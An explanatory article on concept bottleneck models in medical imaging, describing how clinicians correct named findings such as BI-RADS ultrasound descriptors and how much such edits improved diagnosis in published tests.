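# Correcting an AI diagnosis by editing its clinical findings, and whether the corrections hold across hospitals

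## AI diagnosis that passes through named clinical findings

Most AI systems that read medical images go directly from the image to a diagnosis. For example, a neural network takes in the pixels of a breast ultrasound scan and returns a probability that the lump is cancer. No radiologist can interpret the millions of numbers the network uses in between. These networks can be very accurate, but Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that the networks may rely on spurious correlations rather than signs of disease. Software can draw a heat map of the part of the image that influenced the output, but a radiologist can't correct the diagnosis by editing the map.

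A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that a clinician can name, such as an irregular shape or a blurred edge. Researchers call these findings concepts. The model then computes the diagnosis using only the predicted concepts. A radiologist who notices that the model has described the edge incorrectly can enter the right value, and the model recalculates the diagnosis. Papers call this correction an intervention.

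### The vocabulary of breast ultrasound

Breast ultrasound suits this design because radiologists already share a vocabulary for it. The American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which sets the terms for describing a mass. The table follows the ACR's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

| Descriptor | What the radiologist judges | Terms |
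|---|---|---|
| Shape | The outline of the mass | Oval, lobulated, round, irregular |
| Orientation | Whether the mass is wider than it is deep | Parallel, non-parallel |
| Margin | The border with the surrounding tissue | Circumscribed, or non-circumscribed (indistinct, angular, microlobulated, spiculated) |
| Echo pattern | Brightness inside the mass, mostly relative to fat | Anechoic, hyperechoic, isoechoic, hypoechoic, heterogeneous, mixed solid and cystic |
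| Posterior features | The tissue behind the mass | None, enhancement (brighter), shadowing (darker) |
| Calcifications | Bright specks of calcium | In a mass, outside it, or in a duct |

A spiculated margin, for instance, has sharp lines radiating from the mass and is often a sign of malignancy. The radiologist weighs such findings and assigns a category. Category 3 means a cancer risk of at most 2% and usually leads to a repeat scan. Category 5 means a risk of 95% or more. Category 4 covers everything in between and calls for a biopsy, so a radiologist can describe a mass accurately and still be very unsure what it is.

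The vocabulary also changes. The ACR (2025) brought back "lobulated" as a shape and dropped the "combined" posterior pattern, so a mass with any shadowing now counts as shadowing. A model whose labels follow the 2013 edition has no "lobulated" value for anyone to enter.

### The concept encoder and the diagnosis head

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept encoder, written $g$, turns an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, one per concept: perhaps 0.9 for "irregular shape" and 0.2 for "spiculated margin". The diagnosis head, written $f$, turns that list into a diagnosis. The whole prediction is

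$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

A correction replaces one or more entries in the list $g(x)$, after which $f$ runs again. The image plays no further part.

Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, built such a model from 8,854 images of 994 women in a Hawaiian and Pacific registry. They used five of the descriptors (all but calcifications) and reduced each to two values, one suggesting a benign lump and one suggesting cancer. They grouped oval, parallel, circumscribed, anechoic and "no posterior features" as benign, and every other term as suspicious. This keeps the list short, but a radiologist who corrects the margin cannot record whether it is "spiculated" or "indistinct", which may carry different risks.

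Many models use clinical findings without being bottlenecks in this sense. Some predict the findings as a separate output alongside the diagnosis, so overwriting a finding doesn't change the diagnosis. Others combine findings with image features. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, IBUS, which was tested on 14 datasets from outside its training data. IBUS combines BI-RADS terms with the image before it computes a cancer probability. The terms affect that probability, but the image also affects it directly, and a radiologist who corrects the margin finding can't change that direct effect.

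### Where the concept labels come from

The encoder's training images must be labelled with the findings they show, most directly by experts. For Bunnell and colleagues, one breast radiologist with eight years of experience labelled the images without knowing which women had cancer. In *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a radiologist and a sonographer independently labelled six descriptors, and a senior reader with 16 years of experience settled each disagreement. None of the three knew the pathology result. This blinding is important because a reader who knows that a lump is malignant may find its margin more suspicious, and the label then reflects the diagnosis as well as the image.

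Labelling concepts is expensive. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a task with ten concepts needs ten times the labelling. They looked at 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020. Of these, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, so much of what researchers know about corrections comes from work on those photographs. Ten papers used a set of skin lesion images, seven a set of chest X-rays and six a set of knee X-rays.

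Written radiology reports are a cheaper source of labels. Software can extract the findings from the text, and large chest X-ray collections are labeled this way. But if a report doesn't mention a finding, it may have been absent, or the radiologist may have had no reason to bring it up. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes one safeguard, which is to check the model's chest X-ray predictions against the findings in the original reports.

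Language models are the newest source of concepts. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracking brain tumours over time, cites work in which language models, or models that handle both text and images, define the concepts or match them to images, which reduces manual labelling. Skirzyński and colleagues caution that this can add errors that are hard to measure. In *AnyBottle* (2026) an automated agent names the concepts, and the paper recommends human review before anyone relies on them for consequential decisions. If the label "irregular margin" does not match what radiologists mean by the phrase, a radiologist who corrects that finding accurately will still give the head the wrong input.

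### Three ways to train the model

The encoder and the head can learn separately or together. Here $c$ denotes the true concept values, $y$ the true diagnosis, $L_C$ the error on concepts and $L_Y$ the error on the diagnosis.

1. **Independent training.** The encoder learns to predict $c$ from the image. The head learns to predict $y$ from the true concepts, by minimising $L_Y(f(c), y)$. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use.
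2. **Sequential training.** The encoder learns first, in the same way. The head then learns from the encoder's predictions, errors included, by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$.
3. **Joint training.** Both parts learn at once, by minimising $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$. The number $\lambda$ sets how much concept errors count. As it approaches zero, the model turns into an ordinary image-to-diagnosis network.

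The training method determines which inputs the head learns to handle. An independently trained head has only received true values, typically zeros and ones, and a correction supplies the same kind of input. It is weaker in everyday use without corrections, when it receives noisy predictions instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this mismatch as a drawback of independent training. Sequential and joint training have the opposite problem, because the head learns from the encoder's predictions and a corrected value is unfamiliar input.

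Joint training also lets the encoder slightly shift the meaning of a concept if that helps the diagnosis, so the value labelled "margin" may come to include information about more than the margin. Researchers call this leakage. The head also often takes raw scores as input, and these have no fixed value for "present". People usually work around this by entering the 95th percentile of the training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) follows this convention. Joint training consistently beat the alternatives in that paper, which shows why people use it despite these problems.

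### The knee X-ray experiment

Researchers were already using this idea around 2009, when they built face and animal recognisers that predicted attributes first and identities second. Neural networks trained straight from pixels to labels soon overtook them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with a simple method. It resizes one layer of an ordinary neural network so that the layer has one unit per concept, and adds a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept. The paper tested this on bird photographs and knee X-rays.

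The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The data contained 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The model predicted the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard severity scale, which Koh and colleagues reduced to four levels, from 0 to 3. The ten concepts described bone spurs, bone hardening and joint-space narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the knee. The researchers dropped eight other findings, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training images did not show them.

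Predicting the grade through named findings did not reduce accuracy here. Before any correction, the root mean square error (roughly the typical distance between predicted and true grade) was 0.418 for the sequential and joint models, 0.435 for the independent model and 0.441 for an ordinary network.

To test corrections without a radiologist, Koh and colleagues wrote a program that replaced the model's prediction for a concept with the stored label. Nearly all later work tests corrections this way, which is called simulated correction. The program replaced concepts in a set order, starting with those that had helped most on separate validation data. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten replaced, the independent model did best, as its training would suggest. One joint model had a $\lambda$ of only 0.01, so its concepts had drifted from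 their clinical meaning, and replacing them with the true values made its error slightly worse.

When the researchers replaced the small neural network in the head with a plain weighted sum, the uncorrected model was about as accurate as before, but corrections helped less, for reasons they could not explain.

The drop from 0.4 to 0.3 is impressive, but the task favors the method in two ways. First, radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the answer. In breast cancer, by contrast, a pathologist makes the diagnosis from tissue, and the ultrasound descriptors are only indirect evidence of it. Second, the Osteoarthritis Initiative recorded most of the findings only for people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zero for everybody else. A non-zero label is therefore evidence about the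 grade in itself, and a program that makes corrections by copying the labels passes that evidence to the model. The experiment didn't include corrections by real clinicians or a test at another hospital, since training and test patients came from the same study. Koh and colleagues thought that a radiologist working with such a model might do better than either one alone, but said that showing this would take careful human studies.

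### How researchers score a diagnosis

**Accuracy** is the share of cases that the model gets right. If 10 of 100 lumps are malignant, a model that calls every lump benign is 90% accurate but misses every cancer. Accuracy also depends on the cut-off, the probability above which a case counts as disease, and 50% is often a poor choice. For ovarian tumours, for example, experts often recommend a cut-off of a 10% chance of cancer for more extensive surgery (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*).

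**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a random diseased case a higher probability than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lai and colleagues measured how well each expert-labelled descriptor alone separates malignant from benign lumps in 732 cases from BUS-BRA, a public ultrasound collection. Margin scored 0.80, shape 0.77 and orientation 0.71, while calcifications scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. Correcting the margin can therefore improve the diagnosis far more than correcting calcifications. Zhong and colleagues also found margin the most influential descriptor. When they retrained IBUS without it, AUROC across all their test sets fell from 0.824 to 0.781.

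AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so it can miss errors in the probabilities themselves. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, even though no patient would then appear to need surgery.

**Log loss** for each case is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis, so lower is better. Suppose a lump is malignant and a correction raises the predicted probability of cancer from 60% to 80%. Log loss falls from 0.51 to 0.22, but accuracy with a 50% cut-off stays the same. If the correction had instead lowered the probability to 10%, log loss would have risen to 2.30. This sensitivity makes log loss useful for catching harmful corrections.

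### Two questions about an edit

Whether an edit improves the diagnosis depends on what the corrected model is compared with. Skirzyński and colleagues distinguish two baselines, the same model before correction and an ordinary network without concepts, which a hospital could have used instead. In the ultrasound study by Bunnell and colleagues, the simplest bottleneck model had an AUROC of 0.863 before correction, against 0.850 for a network without concepts. Under a stricter rule for matching the detected lumps to the radiologist's outlines, the bottleneck model scored lower, at 0.861 against 0.876. The margins of error overlap, so neither difference is reliable, but a bottleneck model that starts behind the ordinary network has to improve through corrections just to match it.

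The second question is whether the edit still helps at another hospital, where the scanners, the patients and the people reading the images may all differ (site shift). Koh and colleagues ran an early test of something similar with their bird images. They pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 63% of the birds wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. That is encouraging for the bottleneck design, but the backgrounds were artificial and the comparison covered only uncorrected predictions. A model can do well on this test even if a radiologist's edits don't help at a new hospital.

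## What happens when a clinician changes a finding

### One correction, step by step

A small, hypothetical breast ultrasound model has three concepts. Its diagnosis head is linear, so it multiplies each concept value by a fixed weight and adds the results. A radiologist opens a scan and sees the encoder's predictions, which are listed in the middle column below. All the numbers are hypothetical.

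| Finding | Predicted probability | Weight in the head |
|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Non-parallel orientation | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Shadowing | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The head also adds a constant, the bias, which is −2.0 here. Statisticians call the total the logit:

$$z = -2.0 + (0.2 \times 2.5) + (0.3 \times 1.0) + (0.5 \times 0.8) = -0.8.$$

The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the logit into a probability of cancer, which comes to 0.31.

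The radiologist looks at the scan, sees fine lines radiating from the mass, and sets "spiculated margin" to present. The software replaces 0.2 with 1 and runs the head again. The other terms in the sum stay as they were, so the logit changes only by

$$\Delta z = (c - q) \times w,$$

where $q$ is the predicted value, $c$ the corrected value and $w$ the weight. Here that is (1 − 0.2) × 2.5 = 2.0. The logit rises to 1.2 and the probability of cancer to 0.77. The radiologist then decides that there is no shadowing. That edit changes the logit by (0 − 0.5) × 0.8 = −0.4, and the probability falls to 0.69.

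With a cut-off of 0.5, the margin edit changes the result from benign to malignant. But the probabilities 0.31, 0.77 and 0.69 all fall in BI-RADS category 4, so a radiologist who followed the categories would recommend a biopsy every time, despite the large change in probability.

The same change in the logit also has less effect on the probability when the probability is already close to 0% or 100%. Adding 2.0 to a logit of 3 only raises the probability from 95% to 99%. If the head is a neural network, as in the main knee X-ray models, a finding has no fixed weight, because the effect of correcting it can depend on the values of the other findings.

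The edit applies only to this scan. The weights of the encoder and the head don't change, so the encoder may miss a similar margin in the next patient. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) mentions one remedy from 2023, a memory that stores past corrections and reapplies them to similar cases. With such a memory, a radiologist's mistaken correction could also be reapplied to other patients.

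### Confirming a finding, and findings with little weight

Suppose the radiologist instead agrees with the encoder that the margin is not spiculated. The encoder gave spiculation a probability of 0.2, and the radiologist enters 0. The logit falls by 0.5, and the probability of cancer drops from 0.31 to 0.21. It drops even though the two agree, because a definite "no" replaced a doubtful one. This is reasonable if the radiologist is certain. But if the only options are "present" and "absent", a radiologist who is fairly sure has to enter the same 0 as one who has no doubt.

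When the head takes raw scores, confirming a finding can move the diagnosis in the wrong direction. Suppose the encoder gives "spiculated margin" a raw score of 4, and the software replaces the score of a finding marked "present" with the 95th percentile of the training scores, which is 3. When a radiologist confirms the spiculated margin, its score drops from 4 to 3 and the probability of cancer falls. Vandenhirtz and colleagues noticed this problem and required every correction to move the score towards the value the person entered.

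When a radiologist can't see a finding well enough to judge it, entering "absent" is a mistake. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) showed this with bird photographs in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. They picked photographs for which the encoder had every concept right, so corrections should have made no difference. But when their program entered "absent" for features that weren't visible in the photograph, the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting level. A clinical interface would need to let the radiologist skip a finding and leave the prediction unchanged.

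A correction can never move the logit by more than the finding's weight, as long as the values lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the lump in the example is a cancer with shadowing but without a spiculated margin. Setting shadowing to present raises the probability from 31% to only 40%. If the orientation is also non-parallel, entering that raises it to 57%, but only because the head still receives 0.2 for a spiculated margin that isn't there. Once the radiologist sets the margin to absent, the logit is −2.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 = −0.2, which gives 45%. Even with all three findings correct, the probability is below a 50% cut-off, so the radiologist would have to overrule the diagnosis itself.

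### Letting one correction change related findings

In the basic design, correcting the margin leaves the predictions for orientation and shadowing unchanged. Even if spiculated masses in the training data were usually non-parallel too, the model does not use that correlation to update the orientation, so the radiologist has to correct each related finding by hand. Several groups have built models that update related findings automatically, but tested them only with simulated corrections, mostly on photographs of birds and other animals, and without clinicians or data from a second hospital.

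Vandenhirtz and colleagues had the encoder predict how the concepts vary together. For each image, it outputs an average raw score $\mu$ for every concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how strongly each pair of scores rises and falls together. When somebody changes the score of concept $j$ from $\mu_j$ to $\eta_j$, the expected score of concept $k$ shifts by

$$\Delta \mu_k = \frac{\Sigma_{kj}}{\Sigma_{jj}} \, (\eta_j - \mu_j).$$

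If the two concepts are unrelated, $\Sigma_{kj}$ is zero and editing one doesn't change the other. In the ultrasound example, suppose the ratio for margin and orientation is 0.3, and setting the margin to present moves its raw score from −1.39 (a probability of 0.2) to 2.20 (0.9). The raw score for orientation then rises by about 1.08, and its probability goes from 0.3 to 0.56. If the head uses this value, the probability of cancer is 0.81 instead of 0.77.

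That helps if the mass is non-parallel, but if it is parallel, the radiologist's correct edit has turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. Vandenhirtz and colleagues limit how far a correction can move a score, so that one edit doesn't outweigh the information the encoder extracted from the image. Their model outperformed the others most clearly when the program corrected only a few concepts, and a busy clinician is likely to correct only a few. An earlier design, which predicts the concepts one after another, performed as well when the program corrected nearly everything, but it took about 15 times as long to run.

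Concept realignment does the same job with a small extra network. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained this network to predict the true values of the remaining concepts after a user corrects some of them. It never overwrites a value the user has entered, and developers can add it to a finished model without retraining the encoder or the head. On the bird photographs, the model reached its best accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 correction steps instead of about 24. It gained less on photographs of celebrities' faces, where accuracy stayed below 38% even with all eight concepts corrected. These concepts were noisy and left out much of the information the model needed, which realignment can't supply.

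Developers often deal with an incomplete concept set by adding a side channel, which carries extra information from the image directly to the head. As with IBUS, correcting the margin doesn't change this information, which may still reflect the old reading.

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) used the same covariance method to spread corrections into the side channel as well. They cut the bird concepts from 112 to 22 to make the set incomplete. Before any correction, the model without a side channel identified 49% of the birds and the new model identified 68%. With all 22 concepts corrected, the new model identified more than 90%. A simple classifier given the true values of the same 22 concepts identified only 85%, so the side channel was adding useful information.

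The model can also come to rely mostly on the side channel. When the researchers enlarged it from 20 variables to 500 and trained the model in the ordinary way, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy. A clinician with such a model could correct every finding and see hardly any effect. Penalizing the model during training for wrong answers after correction solved the problem at both sizes.

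Marcou and colleagues also saw a sign that spreading corrections can backfire. On the animal photographs, the first few corrections made the concept predictions slightly worse on average, and the predictions recovered only as the program corrected more.

### Choosing which finding to check first

A radiologist may only have time to check one or two findings. Koh and colleagues used the same order for every knee, but choosing findings based on the image may work better. Shin and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which finding to check next, and three of them are easy to try on the ultrasound example.

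One rule picks the finding whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, since the encoder is least sure of it. Another picks the finding that contributes most to the current result, which for a linear head is the size of $q \times w$. A third one estimates how much the diagnosis would change if somebody checked the finding. It computes the diagnosis with the finding set to absent and again with it set to present, measures how far each result lies from the current one, and averages the two distances according to how likely each answer is:

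$$s_j = (1 - q_j)\, D(\hat{y}_{j=0}, \hat{y}) + q_j\, D(\hat{y}_{j=1}, \hat{y}).$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the current prediction, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Finding | Distance from 0.5 (lowest first) | Contribution (highest first) | Expected change (highest first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiculated margin | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.107 |
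| Non-parallel orientation | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| Shadowing | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.017 |

Under the uncertainty rule, the radiologist checks shadowing first and the margin last. The expected-change rule reverses this order, which works better in this example because the margin finding is both wrong and important.

On the bird photographs, however, Shin and colleagues halved the error rate with only 12 corrections when they started with the most uncertain concepts, compared with 43 when they chose concepts at random. On SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images, the expected-change rule did best, though its lead over random choice was smaller. In experiments with artificial data, the ranking of the rules depended on the structure of the data, so a hospital can't assume that the best rule for birds will suit its scans. The expected-change rule also runs the head about twice for every concept,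 but this takes very little time compared with the radiologist's work.

In another comparison, sharing out a total number of corrections across a batch of images worked better than giving every image the same number, since easy images need little checking. A radiology department with a long list of scans could do the same.

All three rules rely on the encoder's confidence. If the encoder had given the spiculated margin a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.2, all three would have ranked it last, although missing it would be the most serious mistake in the example. Shin and colleagues also tried a rule that starts with the largest concept errors. It did exceptionally well on every dataset, but it requires the true labels, which nobody has in the clinic.

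Later methods partly learn from data which concept to correct next. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, a 2023 paper by Chauhan and colleagues, combines ready-made rules using learned weights, according to Vandenhirtz and colleagues. Singhi and colleagues' system picks the next concept after realignment, which updates the remaining predictions following each correction. This avoids asking about a finding that the last answer has already settled. In their 2026 benchmarks, Skirzyński and colleagues returned to a rule close to expected change, selecting the concepts most likely to alter the prediction, up to a fixed limit per case.

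### Letting the model pass findings to an expert

These rules select which finding to check next, but they don't assess whether checking it is worth the time, and they usually assume that the person's answer is right. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) addressed both limitations in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* by using learning to defer, a branch of machine learning in which a model learns when to hand a case to a person. Their model can output "present", "absent" or "defer" for each concept, and it can also defer the final diagnosis.

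The training goal charges 1 for each wrong value, whether it came from the model or the expert, plus a fee $\lambda$ for each question to the expert. (The researchers can't minimise this directly, so they use a smoother stand-in and prove that it leads to the same solution under certain conditions.) The model should therefore defer a concept when

$$P(\text{model wrong}) > \lambda + P(\text{expert wrong}).$$

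Suppose the expert is wrong about each finding 15% of the time and the penalty for asking is 0.10, which makes the threshold 0.25. If the encoder's probabilities in the ultrasound example are reliable, its chance of being wrong is 0.5 for shadowing, 0.3 for orientation and 0.2 for the margin. The system would then ask the radiologist about shadowing and orientation, but not the margin. The goal counts an error on any concept equally, so the margin's large weight in the head doesn't affect which questions are asked. That seems a drawback for medicine, where some findings matter much more than others.

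Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on photographs and on artificial data with simulated experts who were right 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. No clinicians took part. When the expert was always right and the penalty for deferring was very small, the system left every final decision to the expert. A larger penalty made the model answer more often and lowered accuracy.

The test on bird photographs used simulated annotators, whose errors were based on the uncertainty that the original annotators had recorded. In one case the model deferred five of the 112 concepts to them, and their answers corrected the species. Over the whole test, though, deferring concepts to these annotators was no better than deferring only the species. The method also assumes a single expert, and it assigns the same penalty to checking one finding as to making the whole diagnosis, though a finding should be quicker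 to check.

*DeCoDe* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) criticizes deferral methods for usually making either the model or the person decide, when the two together might do better. The paper's system adds a third option, in which both contribute to the decision.

Skirzyński and colleagues (2026) instead use the predicted probability of the diagnosis to decide when a person should check concepts. If the probability falls in a middle band, the model gives no answer and a person verifies a few concepts, which may move the probability out of the band so that the model can answer. They measure the benefit as the share of cases the model answers minus the average share of concepts people check. A model that answers 40% of cases while people check 10% of the concepts would save 30% of the work. They tested this on checking Sudoku boards, so the savings have yet to be shown on medical images.

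### Adding corrections to a model built without concepts

A hospital may already have an accurate network that diagnoses directly from images. A researcher can train a probe, a small add-on model that detects a finding such as "fracture" from the network's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). Koh and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that a probe isn't enough to correct a diagnosis, because even if it detects the fracture, it is unclear how to change the activations so that the network treats only the fracture as absent.

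Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned this into a search problem. Let $z$ be the activations at one layer, $q$ the probe and $c'$ the findings that the clinician wants. The software looks for new activations $z'$ that minimise

$$\lambda \, L\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z').$$

The first term is small when the probe's output on the new activations $z'$ matches the clinician's findings, and the second is small when $z'$ is close to the old activations. A larger $\lambda$ makes matching the findings more important relative to staying close to the old activations. The remaining layers then compute a new diagnosis from $z'$.

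This works only if the network uses the activations that the search changes. It may not, because the probe could find a trace of the fracture that has little influence on the diagnosis. Laguna and colleagues therefore retrained the later layers to give the right answer from edited activations, without changing the earlier layers. The method needs concept labels for only a small set of images. In one experiment with artificial data, corrections still helped when the researchers cut that set to 0.5% of its original size.

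They also tried it on chest X-rays from hospitals in Boston and at Stanford, using simulated corrections. The original networks did not respond to corrections, but the retrained ones did, and they outperformed an ordinary concept bottleneck model. However, the task made it easy for corrections to help. The model had to decide whether an X-ray showed any finding, and the concepts were the individual findings, such as edema or fracture, so the corrected values nearly determined the answer. The researchers ran separate experiments on the two collections, so the results don't show whether a network retrained on the Boston X-rays would respond to corrections on the Stanford ones.

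*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) combines adding concepts after training with the covariance method, because clinicians may otherwise have to correct each related finding separately.

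## How much correct edits improve diagnosis in tests

Correct edits have improved diagnosis on average in most published tests on medical images, but the gains range from barely measurable to very large. In all of these tests, a program rather than a clinician made the corrections. The test patients also came from the same collection as the training patients, so none of the tests examined a move to another hospital.

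### Breast and lung images

Ma and Gilhuijs (2026), in *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, ran the same correction test on three cancer tasks. In two, the model judged whether a mass or a group of calcifications was malignant, using mammograms from the public collection CBIS-DDSM. In the third, it judged lung nodules (small, roundish spots in the lung), using chest CT scans from another public collection, LIDC-IDRI.

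The concepts covered shape, margin and breast density for masses, and form, distribution and breast density for calcifications. The nodules had seven yes-or-no concepts, such as spiculation, a well-defined margin and a diameter of at least 10 mm. The program replaced each concept prediction that was on the wrong side of the cut-off with the stored label, left the other predictions unchanged, and reran the diagnosis head.

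| Task | Test cases | Average AUROC of the concept predictions | Diagnosis AUROC before edits | Diagnosis AUROC after edits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 377 | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 324 | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 213 | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

Correct edits barely improve the diagnosis of masses. The model ranks a random malignant mass below a random benign one 17.5% of the time before the edits and 16.4% afterwards. For nodules, the same figure falls from 23.6% to 9.7%. Ma and Gilhuijs give no margins of error for these gains.

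The gains differ partly because the encoder was worst at the nodule findings, which left the program more mistakes to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was three times as large for calcifications as for masses, even though the encoder predicted calcification findings better.

The definition of the right diagnosis probably matters more. Pathology confirmed the breast diagnoses, according to *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same mammograms. For the nodules, Ma and Gilhuijs instead used radiologists' suspicion scores, counting a nodule as malignant if the median score was above 3 and benign if it was below 3. Apart from size, the findings also came from radiologists' scores. A radiologist who sees spikes around a nodule will tend to rate it as more suspicious,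 so the corrected findings partly record how the radiologists reached the diagnosis. The knee X-ray experiment had a similar problem. In the nodule test, a radiologist who has just reviewed all seven findings could also simply give a suspicion score, which is what the model is trying to predict.

The small gain for masses may come from how the encoder learned. Only 10% of the training patients in this experiment had individual concept labels. For the rest, training pulled the average predictions for benign and malignant cases towards the known frequency of each finding in each group. An encoder can achieve this by raising "spiculated margin" for any mass that looks malignant, whatever its actual margin. Replacing such a value with the true one corrects the finding but removes a clue about the diagnosis. This would fit the mass results, where the diagnosis was fairly good but the findings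 were mediocre. However, this explanation is a guess, because Ma and Gilhuijs did not analyse errors finding by finding.

The shortage of labels also limits how widely the gains apply, because an encoder trained on concept labels for every patient should make fewer mistakes for a radiologist to correct.

### Skin lesions, with sentences in place of numbers

In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let the program edit text. Their system is a language model that takes an image of a skin lesion and writes a short rationale, followed by a diagnosis.

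To make training examples, the researchers' software learned rules that combine pairs of findings, such as one being present and another absent. For each training image, it kept the rules that were true of the image and supported the correct diagnosis. It then removed the overlap between them and listed the findings that were present, those that were absent, and finally the diagnosis. The trained model mentions about six findings per image. An ordinary concept bottleneck model for these images needs 28 values, because the annotations cover seven categories with several options each. The pigment network, for example, can be absent, typical or atypical.

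The correction test used 395 images from Derm7pt, a public skin lesion collection, and the task was to distinguish melanoma from everything else. The program corrected every wrong finding the model had given, but only in cases the model had misdiagnosed. Yang and colleagues did the same with a sequential concept bottleneck model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the other rows and the number of test images.

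| | NeRD | Sequential concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases edited | 73 | 82 |
| Average edits per case | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Accuracy before edits | 80.76% | 78.99% |
| Accuracy after edits | 85.82% | 83.04% |
| Diagnoses corrected | 20 | 16 |
| Edits per corrected diagnosis | About 8 | About 34 |

NeRD needed far fewer edits, but some of that difference comes from how edits are counted. If the bottleneck model classifies an atypical pigment network as typical, the program may have to change two of the 28 values, "typical" to 0 and "atypical" to 1. The same mistake takes one edit in NeRD's rationale, although a dermatologist would make only one judgement in either case.

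NeRD's advantage in accuracy is only four more corrected diagnoses, and the two models started with different mistakes. They also differ in much more than the form of the edit, since NeRD builds on a large pretrained language model and the bottleneck model uses an older and much smaller image network. The sequential bottleneck model was also a weak baseline. Before any edits, its F1 score, which drops when a model misses melanomas or raises false alarms, was 35%, compared with 51% for a jointly trained bottleneck model and 60% for NeRD. Yang and colleagues did not report corrections for the joint version.

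After every stated error was fixed, NeRD still misdiagnosed 53 of the 73 lesions, and the bottleneck model still misdiagnosed 66 of 82.

The corrections were stored annotations, although Yang and colleagues call this an expert-in-the-loop study. Experts took part in a separate test, in which they read rationales without seeing the images and judged how likely melanoma was. For the Derm7pt lesions, three people with dermatology training each read rationales for eight cases. On a scale from −2 (confidently wrong) to +2 (confidently right), their judgements averaged 1.17 with NeRD's selection of findings and 0.67 with a full list of all annotated findings. When the researchers randomly removed one or two findings from NeRD's selection, the average fell to 0.83. This is some evidence that a short rationale can be enough for a reader, though each average rests on only 24 judgements. The test didn't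 measure whether experts can spot and correct the model's errors.

### How editing a sentence differs from editing a number

In a bottleneck model with a linear head, a radiologist could calculate the effect of an edit in advance from the finding's weight. NeRD has no such weight. The program replaces a phrase such as "typical pigment network" with "atypical pigment network" and puts the corrected rationale in front of the prompt, and the language model then generates a new diagnosis. The effect of the new phrase can depend on the rest of the text, and the design doesn't guarantee that it will have any. Yang and colleagues don't specify whether the prompt still includes the image. If it does, the image can also affect the diagnosis directly, much as a side channel does.

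A rationale also leaves out most of the possible findings. The program corrected wrong statements but did not add findings that the model had failed to mention, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a dermatologist wrote in a missing one. However, a dermatologist can express doubt in text, for instance by writing "possibly atypical", while many bottleneck interfaces accept only "present" or "absent". Nobody has tested whether NeRD would weight such a phrase correctly.

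MedCBR, the system that Harmanani and colleagues built, also presents findings, a diagnosis and a written explanation, but a radiologist cannot change its predicted probability of cancer by editing the explanation. The system computes the diagnosis directly from image features. A second model then receives the diagnosis and the predicted findings, with instructions to assume that the diagnosis is correct, and writes the explanation.

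### Earlier work on ultrasound

Correct edits modestly improved diagnosis in an earlier example, the breast ultrasound model from Bunnell and colleagues. The test set contained 1,684 images of 200 women. A program changed only the descriptors that the model had wrong, in one of two ways. A minimal correction moved the predicted probability of the correct descriptor just past the halfway point, to 0.51, while a maximal correction moved it to 0.99.

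| Diagnosis head | AUROC before edits | After minimal correction | After maximal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
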